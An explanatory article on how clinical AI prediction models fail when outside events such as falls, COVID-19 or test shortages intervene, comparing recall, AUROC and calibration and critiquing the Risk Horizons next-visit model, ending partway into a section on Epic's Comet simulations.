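# How AI forecasts of patient outcomes fail when outside events intervene, and how to report it

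## What a clinical forecast can and cannot know about outside events

A clinical prediction model is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of a medical event from the information in their record. It can be anything from an equation with a few terms to a neural network with millions of parameters. Health services use these models to choose who should get a preventive drug, an operation or closer monitoring. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives two well-known examples: QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, and EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery.

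Clinical forecasting models learn from what happened to earlier patients. An external event changes a patient's outcome but does not arise from the illness recorded in their history. Examples include a fall on a wet floor, an epidemic or a clinic closure. Different kinds of event cause forecasts to fail in different ways, and whether anyone notices depends on how they measure the forecast's performance.

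### From a record to a forecast

The input to a clinical forecasting model is a patient's record, held as a list of coded entries (diagnoses, test results, prescriptions), each with a date or an age. The simplest forecast is a risk score. In *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool*, Archer, Relton and colleagues (2024) fitted a model, eFalls, to the records of 660,417 people aged 65 or over in Wales. It estimates a person's chance of an emergency department visit or hospital admission with a fall or fracture within a year. It uses 75 predictors, including age, the number of medicines the person takes and conditions such as dementia. Each predictor contributes a weight, the weights add up to a total, LP, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−LP) converts LP to a probability. For example, an LP of −3.5 gives a probability of about 3%.

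Other models estimate a probability for every code in their vocabulary and rank the codes by how likely they are to come next. Repeated events, meaning diagnoses, procedures or drugs already in the patient's record, tend to rank highest, because someone who takes a blood-pressure tablet this month will probably take it next month. A novel event is one that appears in the patient's record for the first time. Most novel events are not external. For example, a first diagnosis of kidney disease in a patient with diabetes is novel, but it arises from the illness.

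A model can also simulate a patient's whole future course of disease. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M, a small model similar in design to the language models behind chatbots, on 402,799 participants in the research cohort UK Biobank. Its input is a patient's sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, and a sequence of first diagnoses with the patient's age at each. The model uses these to calculate a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. The program then randomly draws the next event and the time until it happens, based on those rates. It adds that event to the sequence, recalculates the rates and draws again.

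Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to simulate one future for each of about 63,600 people from their histories up to age 60. The simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, but on average only 17% of the diagnoses simulated for individuals in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% when using age and sex alone. Delphi-2M includes a diagnosis only the first time it appears, and counting repeated events would have raised the individual figure.

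### How to score a forecast

Recall is the share of actual events that the model had listed. If a patient has five events in a year and four were among the model's ten highest-ranked predictions, recall at 10 is 80%. Recall counts every event equally, so a model can reach 80% by listing four repeat prescriptions and missing a broken hip. For a risk score, recall depends on the chosen threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 434 women with a malignant tumour, 414 had an estimated risk of at least 10%, so recall at that threshold was 95%. This figure leaves out the 164 women with benign tumours who also had an estimated risk of at least 10%.

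Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is AUROC, also called AUC or the c-statistic. It takes every pair of one patient with the outcome and one without, and gives the share in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk. Suppose two patients who fell had predicted risks of 8% and 3%, and three who did not fall had 5%, 2% and 1%. The patient who fell has the higher risk in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

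Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. A quick way to check it is to divide the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX this ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, even though its AUROC was 0.91. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, and good ranking guarantees very little about calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery.

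Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. Sometimes the mix of patients changes while the risk for any given type of patient stays the same, as when a model built on adults is applied to children. Elayan and colleagues call this case-mix shift. Sometimes the risk itself changes for patients whose recorded characteristics are the same. Both seem to have happened at once in heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, EuroSCORE's average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, so patients were getting riskier on its predictors, but actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

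### Three kinds of external event

The same kind of individual accident has usually happened to many earlier patients, so the data contain a base rate for it. Serious falls or fractures affected 4.9% of the people in the Welsh records within a year, and 2.9% of the 81,685 people in Bradford on whom Archer and colleagues tested eFalls. A model can learn that rate and, to some extent, who is most at risk, but not when a particular person will fall. The fall at home that a next-visit model failed to predict was an accident of this kind.

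A shared shock affects many patients at once and is of a kind absent from the training data. A new virus is one example, and sepsis alerts surged in US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived. Because the model has no base rate to learn from, its errors can run in the same direction across a whole hospital. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 2016 and 2017 visits to an emergency department near Perth, Australia, to predict who would need admission. They then ran it unchanged on visits from 2018 to 2023. AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in training, but the forecast of beds needed, almost exact in training, was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The forecast was worst in the first quarter of 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave. The virus may not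 explain all of the error, since the mix of presenting complaints had been drifting for years.

A change in care alters how doctors treat patients or what ends up in the record. In June 2024 a manufacturer ran short of the bottles that laboratories use to test blood for bacteria. Doern, Whitman and colleagues (2025), in *Blood culture bottle shortage mitigation efforts*, describe how their health system in Virginia asked doctors to ration the tests, and daily cultures dropped from 140 to 90. In the main emergency department the share of positive results rose from 10.2% to 19.5% because doctors were testing the likelier cases, not because infections had doubled. The system was on course to diagnose about 125 patients with bloodstream infection that July, compared with an average of 136.5 in the two previous Julys. Any model with culture orders or results among its predictors would have received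 the same codes as before, but their meaning had changed. In a poll by Green, Ryder and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Crisis into Opportunity*, 64% of 202 respondents said that their hospital had also limited blood cultures.

New drugs can change the outcome being forecast. *Modeling cystic fibrosis patient prognosis* presents a tool for predicting lung transplantation and survival in the period before highly effective drugs for the disease. In late 2019, US regulators approved a three-drug combination that extended such treatment to nearly 90% of American patients. Drugs of this class have since significantly reduced the number of lung transplants, according to *Clinical Disorders in Cystic Fibrosis That Affect Emergency Procedures*. A transplant forecast that was sound in 2018 would probably now overstate the risk for most patients with the same history.

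A single outside event can cause several kinds of disruption. COVID-19 was a shared shock, and it also changed what hospitals recorded and how doctors made decisions, as Elayan and colleagues note.

### Thirty falls among a thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 3% risk of a serious fall in the coming year. A model that assigns each patient a 3% risk is calibrated because it predicts 30 falls and about 30 happen. If the falls are independent, the standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 5.4, so in most years the count will be between 20 and 40.

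When the same model lists each patient's ten most likely events, someone with diabetes and high blood pressure may easily have ten, including repeat prescriptions, blood tests and a clinic visit, that are more likely than the 3% chance of a fall. If this is true of every patient, falls never appear on a list, and recall at 10 for falls is 0 out of 30. The model's arithmetic is still correct, because forecasting "no fall" for each patient is right 97 times in 100. Each miss is also a plausible error, a wrong forecast that still fits the patient's known conditions, so it doesn't look wrong to a reader.

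Simulating patients' futures does not help much in identifying who will fall. If each of the 1,000 patients had one simulated future, about 30 of those futures would include a fall, which is the right total. But those 30 patients would be a random draw, and on average only 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9 of them would really fall. Delphi-2M has a milder form of the same problem, since it predicts group rates well but has modest accuracy for individuals.

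A fixed alarm threshold can have the same effect as the ten-item list. In *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts death in hospital on 110 intensive-care stays, 33 of which ended in death. The model ranked patients somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.64) but flagged nobody at a threshold of 50%. The sample is small. The same failure had already occurred in the data source that supplied the training cases, so dataset shift was not the root cause.

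Suppose the risk of a fall then doubles to 6%, perhaps because a service that helped people at home has closed, but nothing in the records changes.

| | Risk stays at 3% | Risk doubles to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Falls the model predicts | 30 | 30 |
| Falls that happen | about 30 | about 60 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Recall at 10 for falls | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is zero and AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the doubling. AUROC is 0.5 because everyone has the same predicted risk, but it would barely change even if the model did separate patients. If half the patients had a risk of 1% and half 5%, AUROC would be about 0.67 before the doubling and 0.68 after it. Only calibration shows the change clearly, since 60 falls is more than five standard deviations above 30. A doctor looking at one patient who fell could not tell whether the risk had doubled.

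eFalls has missed in both directions. In Bradford its AUROC was 0.82 but the ratio of observed to expected falls was 0.43, so the model predicted more than twice as many as occurred. Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, then applied the unchanged formula to 32,410 patients aged 18 to 65 at a health trust in northern England. Falls ran 60% above prediction, and among women at about double, while AUROC held at 0.78. These are gaps between populations rather than a sudden jump within one, but the pattern is that of the table. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, found a small version of it over time in Polish intensive care. A model fitted to earlier admissions predicted 44.4% mortality for the latest period and 40.5% died, with the ranking intact. They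 call this level drift, as opposed to structural drift, in which the relative weights of the predictors stop applying.

Level drift is easy to repair once someone has measured it. Chen and colleagues rescaled all the risks to fit the new patients, which brought the ratio to 1.0 and left the ranking unchanged. But this repair requires outcomes from the new situation. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* reports the same problem with dengue fever, whose prevalence changes with the seasons. If the current prevalence is unknown, the risks can be corrected only by collecting new data. Likewise, if fall risk suddenly doubles, nobody can correct the model's forecasts until the new falls have been counted.

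### Chance and ignorance

The 30 missed falls come from chance that no data would remove, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The missed doubling comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that data could reduce. A rate of 3% estimated from 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, and with 100,000 patients the error shrinks to about 0.05. The larger sample leaves little uncertainty about the rate, but whether a given patient will fall is as uncertain as before.

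Training on more patients, however, removes only part of the uncertainty about an individual's risk. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models at each of several sample sizes to estimate cancer risk for the same 100 women with ovarian tumours. When only the random training sample varied, the middle 95% of a woman's estimates spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When the modelling choices, measurements and hospital varied too, the span was still 39 points with 10,000. Average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout. The 39 is a rough figure, because the large training sets were synthetic and the researchers chose which variations to try, but the difference between 4 and 39 points is too large for these limitations to explain.

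For a new virus, more of the same data may not improve a forecast. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for a toy problem. A hidden coin flip decides the outcome in one type of case, but every training example comes from another type, where the coin has no influence. The forecast stays at 50:50 even after a million such examples, whereas one example of the first type is enough to determine the outcome. Young distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data reduces from ignorance that only data from elsewhere reduces. If a few training examples come from the first type, the number of records needed is inversely proportional to their share. Hospital records from 2019 contained almost no information specific to COVID-19, though older respiratory infections presumably offered some hints.

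*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) suggests that a patient whose course is uncertain because of chance may need closer monitoring, since several outcomes remain possible. High uncertainty in the model itself is instead a warning that the training data may include few patients like this one.

### Unexpected by what standard?

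How much of an outcome seems due to chance depends on what has been measured. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random for most purposes, although anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. The same is true of falls. In Bradford, 188 of 32,732 people in the "fit" category had a serious fall within the year (0.6%), compared with 1,021 of 9,763 people with severe frailty (10.5%). People who fell took a median of seven medicines, compared with four for those who didn't. In a model without any information on frailty, the eighteenfold difference in risk between the fit and severely frail groups would look like chance.

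*JUCAL* (2026) states as a general rule that more patients reduce ignorance, while more measurements per patient reduce apparent chance and can add ignorance. There is no natural place to stop measuring. Barreñada and colleagues argue that no truly individual risk exists, because every patient belongs to countless groups, each with its own rate. In practice, though, additional measurements bring diminishing returns. Among severely frail patients in Bradford, eFalls had an AUROC of only 0.64, and about nine in ten of these patients had no serious fall.

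The likelihood of a fall also depends on which falls the model counts. Around a third of people over 65 fall at least once a year, but eFalls counts only falls and fractures that lead to an emergency department visit or hospital admission. If the target were any fall, a fall could well be among a frail patient's ten most likely events. But many of those falls never reach a medical record, so a model built from records would have little data on them.

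## A fall at home that a next-visit model did not foresee

One recorded fall broke a bone in the face of a patient with kidney disease and cancer. A model had used the patient's earlier hospital visits to forecast the next one, and it predicted worsening kidney and heart disease. Qu and Färber (2026) present the model in *GRAIL* and call it Risk Horizons in the fuller account of their work. They argue that such misses reflect the intrinsic uncertainty of a patient's future, not arbitrary behaviour by the model. If they are right, a better model could not have forecast this visit much more accurately from the same history.

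### How Risk Horizons makes a forecast

The model takes a patient's hospital visits in order, with each visit represented as an unordered set of codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. For the next visit, it produces a ranked list of codes of each type.

The model starts from a graph, a network in which every medical code is a point. Some of the links come from standard coding systems. In the drug classification, for example, A (digestive and metabolic drugs) links to A10 (diabetes drugs), which links to A10A (insulins). Diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which branches in a similar way.

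The other links come from the training patients' records. Risk Horizons links code a to code b if b appears unusually often in the same visit as a, or in the visit after it. The measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a → b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the share of cases in which b accompanies or follows a. Suppose 10% of visits include a and 5% include b. Chance alone would pair them in 0.5% of cases. If the actual share is 2%, PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. The model keeps a link if PMI is above zero, the pair occurs at least three times, and the link reappears in at least half of the random resamples of the data. These links are associations and need not be causal.

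Training then gives each code a position in a 64-dimensional hyperbolic space, a curved space with far more room near its edge than near its centre. Trees fit well there because their branches also multiply from one level to the next. At the model's starting curvature, points 50%, 90% and 99% of the way from the centre to the edge are 1.1, 2.9 and 5.3 units from the centre, respectively. Training pulls linked codes together and, for each link, pushes ten randomly chosen codes away.

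The model summarises a visit by averaging the positions of the visit's codes. During training, it hides 30% of the codes and adjusts the positions so that the hidden codes lie close to the average of the rest. The main version keeps four summaries per visit, which seems to help when a patient has several unrelated problems.

To make a forecast, the program finds the code that best represents the latest visit. It then collects as candidates the more specific codes beneath that code in the tree, the codes linked to it within a visit, and the codes linked to it in the following visit. A geometric filter favours candidates that lie "downstream", in the direction from the top of the tree through the current code. The program ranks the candidates by their distance from the visit summary and keeps about 100 of each type. This patient-specific list is the "risk horizon" in the name.

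In an optional last step, a large language model receives the list of candidates and the codes from the patient's most recent visit. It can reorder the candidates but cannot add any. Each candidate's final score is λ × (language-model score) + (1 − λ) × (geometric score), where λ is the weight given to the language model's score.

A facial fracture can therefore get onto the list only if such fractures accompanied or followed the patient's current codes in the training records more often than expected by chance. Qu and Färber acknowledge that reordering the list cannot recover an event that is missing from it.

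### The data and the main scores

Qu and Färber tested the model mainly on MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, the database covers patients admitted to intensive care or the emergency department from 2008 to 2019, with dates shifted to protect privacy. The test used 34,775 patients with at least two visits each. Their 97,943 visits gave 63,168 prediction pairs, each a history and the visit that followed it. The average visit had 16.5 diagnoses, 3.2 procedures and 13.1 drugs.

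The researchers put 80% of patients in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 10% in the test set. The test patients came from the same years as the training patients because the researchers did not split the data by date. Because of this design, and because the data end in 2019, the results apply to individual accidents but not to a shared shock such as COVID-19.

Recall at 10, averaged over five runs, was as follows:

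| Method | Diagnoses | Procedures | Drugs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last visit | 0.190 | 0.166 | 0.452 | 0.269 |
| Med-BERT | 0.249 | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.402 |
| Risk Horizons without a language model | 0.195 | 0.298 | 0.579 | 0.357 |
| Risk Horizons with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.425 |

Med-BERT, a neural network that processes a patient's codes in sequence without a candidate list, beat the basic version of Risk Horizons overall. The basic version predicted diagnoses barely better than copying them from the previous visit. With the language model, Risk Horizons had the best overall score of the methods tested, but it still missed about 70% of diagnoses.

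Part of that shortfall is unavoidable because recall at 10 counts only ten predictions. For a visit with 16 diagnoses, even a perfect forecast can reach only 10/16, or 63%. In *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research*, Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-5, searches of the medical literature and a model trained on records, and reached 39% on diagnoses from the same database. They used a different group of patients, so the gap between 31% and 39% may not be due to the method.

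A shorter account of Qu and Färber's work, dated February 2026, has much higher scores. With a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, recall at 10 for diagnoses was 0.618, compared with 0.213 for the same model in the fuller account. The February test had 14,013 patients and left out rare codes, which would make the task easier. Its visit figures are also inconsistent, since 183,965 visits would be about 13 per patient and the stated average is three. The lower scores seem safer to use.

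### The two patients

Qu and Färber illustrate the model with two cases. The forecast's average recall was 0.83 for a patient having chemotherapy and 0.083 for the patient with kidney disease and cancer.

Chemotherapy usually comes in scheduled cycles, so the next visit tends to bring the same cancer diagnosis, the same procedures and many of the same drugs. For the other patient, the forecast of kidney and heart decline was wrong but reasonable given the history, and a clinician who read the list before the fall would have had little reason to doubt it.

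But the case is weaker evidence for intrinsic uncertainty than it looks. People in Bradford who fell tended to be frailer and to take more medicines, and the same may well have been true of this patient, who had kidney disease and cancer. A very good model might have given this patient a fall risk of 10% instead of 3%. Even then, a list of ten would probably not have included a fall, for the reason given in the example of the thousand patients.

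Both a perfect model and a poor one would probably have missed this fall, so telling them apart requires knowing what probability each assigned to an injury. Risk Horizons ranks codes by a score based on distance, which is not a probability, so we can't tell whether it rated a fracture as a 3% risk or as practically impossible.

Two hand-picked patients also cannot show how common each kind of case is. To show that, Qu and Färber split the results by whether an event was already in the patient's history.

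### Repeated and novel events

The split covers the version of Risk Horizons without a language model:

| | Share of events that were repeated | Share that were novel | Recall, repeated | Recall, novel | Weakly supported share of novel events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0.646 | 0.084 | 2.2% |
| Procedures | 13.4% | 86.6% | 0.707 | 0.171 | 6.9% |
| Drugs | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0.854 | 0.339 | 0.0% |

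Qu and Färber do not state how many guesses counted towards these figures. The averages the figures imply only roughly match recall at 10, so the table is more useful for comparisons than for exact values.

The model correctly predicted about 65 of every 100 repeated diagnoses but only 8 of every 100 novel ones. Repeated diagnoses made up 28% of the total but about three-quarters of the correct predictions (0.282 × 0.646 = 0.182, out of 0.242 in all). Novel diagnoses made up about 87% of the misses.

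"Weakly supported" events are codes that never appear in the history part of any patient's record in the analysed sample. The model almost never recovered them, since it had practically nothing to learn from. But even if it missed every one, they would account for only 2.4% of the missed novel diagnoses and 8% of the missed novel procedures. The facial fracture probably wasn't one of them, because emergency departments see such fractures regularly.

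Qu and Färber write that many novel events were injuries, acute complications or unexpected interventions, which are hard to foresee from a patient's history. They do not count these kinds of events, so the share of accidents among the misses is unknown, although it matters a great deal to their argument.

An older dataset allows a rough guess. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) reports that about a third of patients (33.5%) in MIMIC-III, the intensive-care dataset that preceded MIMIC-IV, had at least one code for an external cause, such as a fall or a traffic accident. That category also includes side effects of drugs and complications of surgery, so true accidents were rarer. Even if a third of visits in MIMIC-IV followed an accident and each accident added three diagnosis codes, accidents would add an average of one code per visit, compared with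 the roughly 11 novel diagnoses per visit that the model missed.

The estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, since an accident can lead to complications that each have their own code. Even so, accidents would explain only a minority of the missed diagnoses.

### Other reasons why a diagnosis can be new

Some "novel" diagnoses are probably old illnesses under new codes. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* notes that MIMIC-IV uses the ninth edition of the ICD for 2008 to 2015 and the tenth for 2016 to 2019. High blood pressure is 4019 in the ninth edition and I10 in the tenth. If a patient had high blood pressure at visits in 2014 and 2017, a comparison of codes would count the 2017 diagnosis as novel.

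Qu and Färber kept both editions, with 63% of their diagnosis codes coming from the tenth and 37% from the ninth. Other papers have avoided the problem. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) converted the older codes to the tenth edition first, and *Exploring Predictive Factors for Heart Failure Progression in Hypertensive Patients* excluded patients who had codes from both.

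It is unclear how many diagnoses this affects, because only patients with visits both before and after the switch are exposed to it. The drug codes use a single system throughout, and drugs had by far the smallest share of novel events. That would fit the switch having inflated the count for diagnoses, but it could also be because people tend to stay on the same drugs for years. If the switch did inflate the count, some of the misses came from an outside event unrelated to patients' health, an administrative change in how hospitals record illness.

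Short histories are probably a bigger factor. Each of the 34,775 patients contributed one pair in which the history was a single visit, and these pairs make up 55% of all 63,168. A patient with longstanding asthma who first came in for a broken wrist may have no asthma code until the second visit. The asthma then counts as novel, although a doctor could have learned of it by asking.

Fine distinctions between codes add to the total. Qu and Färber give the example of a model that predicts type 2 diabetes without complications when the real code is type 2 diabetes with kidney complications. This is a miss under exact matching, and if the patient's diabetes was previously uncomplicated, the new code is also a novel event. The graph contains 25,711 diagnosis codes, so many near misses of this type are possible.

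Finally, many first occurrences are to some extent predictable. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) predicted first onsets of seven diseases over two years with an average AUROC of 0.78. In *EviCare*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a model trained on records with a language model and scored novel diagnoses separately on MIMIC-IV and its predecessor. On novel diagnoses, their system beat the alternatives by an average of 31%. They predicted broad groups of diagnoses, which is easier than predicting exact codes. Still, if one method can do that much better than another with the same histories, part of the error on novel diagnoses comes from the method and not from chance.

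### Are the plausible errors a finding or a product of the design?

Qu and Färber claim that the misses are intrinsic, so no model given the same history could have avoided most of them. They also claim that the wrong guesses remain clinically related to the patient's condition. The evidence for the second claim is better but harder to interpret.

The model does well on two measures based on the tree of codes. Hierarchy distance is the number of steps in the tree between a predicted code and the real one. Ancestor match is the share of predictions that belong to the same higher-level group as the real code. The model's strongest results are in the February account, in which it had to name the main diagnosis of the next visit. Its average distance was 1.98 steps, compared with 3.62 for a standard neural network, and its ancestor match was 97%, compared with 58%.

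However, these averages seem to include correct predictions, which have a distance of zero. Two different codes under the same parent are two steps apart, so an average below two almost certainly includes many correct predictions. A model that is right more often will then have a lower average distance even if its errors are no closer to the correct code. In the February test, the model was exactly right 67% of the time and the standard network 13%.

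The results are hard to reconcile once the hits are excluded. If hits count as matches, about 92% of the model's errors were in the right higher-level group, compared with 52% for the standard network. But if hits count as zero steps, the model's errors were 6.0 steps from the truth on average, compared with 4.1 for the network. Perhaps the researchers averaged the distances in some other way. Without the details, neither number is much use for judging the errors alone.

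The fuller account has more modest results. On MIMIC-IV, hierarchy distance improved clearly only for procedures. Qu and Färber also tested the model on eICU, a database of intensive-care stays from more than 200 US hospitals, and compared it there with a simple search for the nearest codes in the same hyperbolic space that did not use the patient-specific list. The table below divides each average distance by the share of events missed to estimate how far off the misses were. This estimate assumes that a hit counts as zero distance and that the researchers measured from each real event to the closest of ten guesses.

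| eICU | Average distance, simple search | Average distance, Risk Horizons | Estimated distance of misses, simple search | Estimated distance of misses, Risk Horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 1.34 | 1.30 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Procedures | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Drugs | 1.90 | 1.83 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, the whole improvement in distance comes from extra hits, and the misses are about as far from the truth as before. Ancestor match for procedures was also nearly the same for both methods, at 95.9% and 95.6%. Most procedure codes in eICU sit in a tree about three levels deep, so nearly any two of them are closely related.

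More fundamentally, both measures compare the forecast with what happened, but plausibility depends on what was already known about the patient. Kidney disease and the facial fractures from the fall are in different chapters of the ICD, so the path between them runs through the top of the tree. By hierarchy distance, the forecast of kidney decline was therefore about as wrong as a forecast can be. Errors like this one would score as arbitrary on both measures, so the measures cannot show that they are plausible.

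The model's design also ensures that its predictions look somewhat plausible. The program builds a list of about 100 candidate diagnoses, or 0.4% of those in the graph, by choosing ones linked to the patient's current codes. Ten codes drawn at random from that list would probably look reasonable to a doctor. When Qu and Färber removed the links learned from patients' records, overall recall at 10 fell from 0.357 to 0.005, so the model's recall depends almost entirely on those links. For a patient with kidney disease, the model can choose only from diagnoses that usually accompany or follow it, so even its wrong predictions will seem related to the disease.

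The plausibility still has some value, because a list built on the same principles can be bad. When the researchers replaced the hyperbolic space with a flat one and kept the rest of the method, overall recall fell to 0.155. Keeping absurd guesses away from a doctor is also a reasonable aim. But a filter that does this can also block a correct guess that looks odd, and injuries are likely to be among the events it blocks. The plausibility of the errors is then partly a result of the filter, and is weak evidence about why the model was wrong.

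The evidence that the misses are intrinsic is weaker still. Adding Llama 3.3 70B raised recall at 10 for diagnoses from 0.195 to 0.306 with the same candidate lists and no new information about the patients, so at least those 11 percentage points of misses were ranking errors. They may have been mostly repeated diagnoses, since the language model received only the latest visit and the basic version had missed about a third of the repeats.

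On eICU, the model put 45% of the real diagnoses in its top ten, while a perfect reordering of the candidates would have put 89% there. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in their system on MIMIC-III. It scored 29 on a measure that combines recall with the accuracy of the guesses, and a perfect selection from the same candidates would have scored 38. These ceilings assume hindsight. If a fall has a 3% chance and is on the list, a perfect reordering moves it to the top for exactly the patients who later fell, which no forecaster could do. The best achievable scores therefore lie somewhere between the current scores and the ceilings.

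Three pieces of evidence that could have supported the claim are missing. Qu and Färber did not report the hierarchy measures separately for repeated and novel events, so the good averages may come largely from chronic illnesses that were easy to predict. They also did not ask clinicians to rate the plausibility of the errors, or label which visits followed an external event. They showed that the model predicts the continuation of a known illness well but predicts new events poorly. Some of the new events were surely accidents that nobody could have predicted, but nothing in the results suggests that most of them were.

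### An experiment that would settle it

The data for a proper test already exist. MIMIC-IV contains the codes, and its discharge summaries describe why each patient came in. Qu and Färber's test set has about 6,300 histories, each paired with the next visit, and that should be enough.

Researchers would first have to remove diagnoses that only appear to be new. They could use only visits coded in ICD-10, or convert the older codes, and they could require at least two or three earlier visits per patient. They would then sort the next visits by cause. In ICD-10, codes beginning with S or T cover injuries and poisonings, and codes beginning with V, W, X or Y give the external cause, with W00 to W19 for falls. The same ranges include drug side effects and complications of surgery, which should go in a separate group because they often arise from the treatment of a known illness.

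External-cause codes alone would not be reliable enough. In MIMIC-III, 26% of patients had one in the records from 2001 to 2008, compared with 43% in those from 2008 to 2012. Accidents are unlikely to have become that much more common, so recording habits or the mix of patients probably changed. Two clinicians could read a few hundred discharge summaries to estimate how many accidents the codes miss.

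The simplest analysis would leave out accidents and recalculate recall for novel diagnoses. If accidents make up a tenth of novel diagnoses and the model misses every one, recall would rise only from 0.084 to 0.093. It would double only if accidents made up half. A result close to 0.09 would refute the idea that accidents explain the low recall. The analysis would take perhaps a few days.

To test plausibility, clinicians would read a patient's history and then a list of ten diagnoses for the next visit, and judge whether the list made sense. They would know neither where the list came from nor what happened to the patient. The lists would come from five sources:

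- the ten highest-ranked diagnoses from Risk Horizons
- ten diagnoses drawn at random from the same patient's candidate list
- the forecast of a model without a candidate list, such as Med-BERT
- the Risk Horizons forecast for a different patient of the same age and sex
- ten diagnoses that the patient really had at the next visit.

The random draws are the most important comparison. If clinicians find them as plausible as the model's own top ten, the plausibility comes from the candidate list and the ranking adds nothing. The forecasts for other patients would show whether the lists fit the individual or would suit almost any sick older person. The real diagnoses would show how often true diagnoses look implausible, which may be quite often after an accident. About 290 lists from each source would be enough to detect a drop in the share rated plausible from 80% to 70%, with 80% power at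 a 5% significance level.

Blinded ratings are practical in this field. Wang and colleagues had physicians rate documents retrieved to support forecasts, without telling them which system had found each one. On two datasets, the physicians rated 51% and 68% of the documents from Wang and colleagues' system useful, compared with 22% and 39% of those from GPT-5 with web search. They judged only the documents, not whether a wrong forecast was sensible.

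Ratings cannot show whether a miss was intrinsic, because a model can ignore a real warning in the record and still produce a sensible-looking list. To find out, researchers would need to convert the model's scores into probabilities of injury and check their calibration. If groups with predicted risks of 2% and 10% are later injured at about those rates, most of the individual misses are due to chance, given the information that model uses. If both groups have the same injury rate, or if a dedicated falls model separates high-risk from low-risk patients much better using the same records, the history held a warning that Risk Horizons failed to use.

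## Epic's simulated patient futures, and test designs that hide failures

Risk Horizons gives each code a rank but no probability. Comet, a family of models from the medical records company Epic, simulates many possible futures for a patient. The share of those futures that contain a given event is an estimate of its risk, which researchers can compare with what happened.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on the records of 118 million adults in Cosmos, a database that pools data from 310 health systems. The records run from January 2012 to April 2025 and contain 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Epic later renamed the family Curiosity. Epic (2026) describes uses from personalised care to planning hospital resources. It cites more than 300 million patients,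 which matches the size of the whole database, not the filtered set used in the paper.

Hospital planners would need such forecasts most in a year unlike the ones before it. The published tests of Comet and most similar models cannot show how the models would perform in such a year, because of how researchers choose the test patients and which events they count.

### How simulated timelines become a risk

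Comet's input is a patient's record, split into tokens from a vocabulary of 7,105. A diagnosis takes one to three tokens. A laboratory result takes two, one for the test and one for the value's decile among all results of that test. Other tokens represent elapsed time, in ranges from 1–5 minutes to 3–6 months.

As with Delphi-2M, the program simulates a future by drawing randomly from the model's probabilities. Here it draws one token at a time, up to 2,000 tokens per timeline. Time tokens move the simulated clock forward. The program restarts from the real history for each timeline and produces 20 to 80 in total, depending on the task.

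The risk of an event within a given period is:

risk = timelines with the event ÷ (timelines with the event + timelines that reach the end of the period without it)

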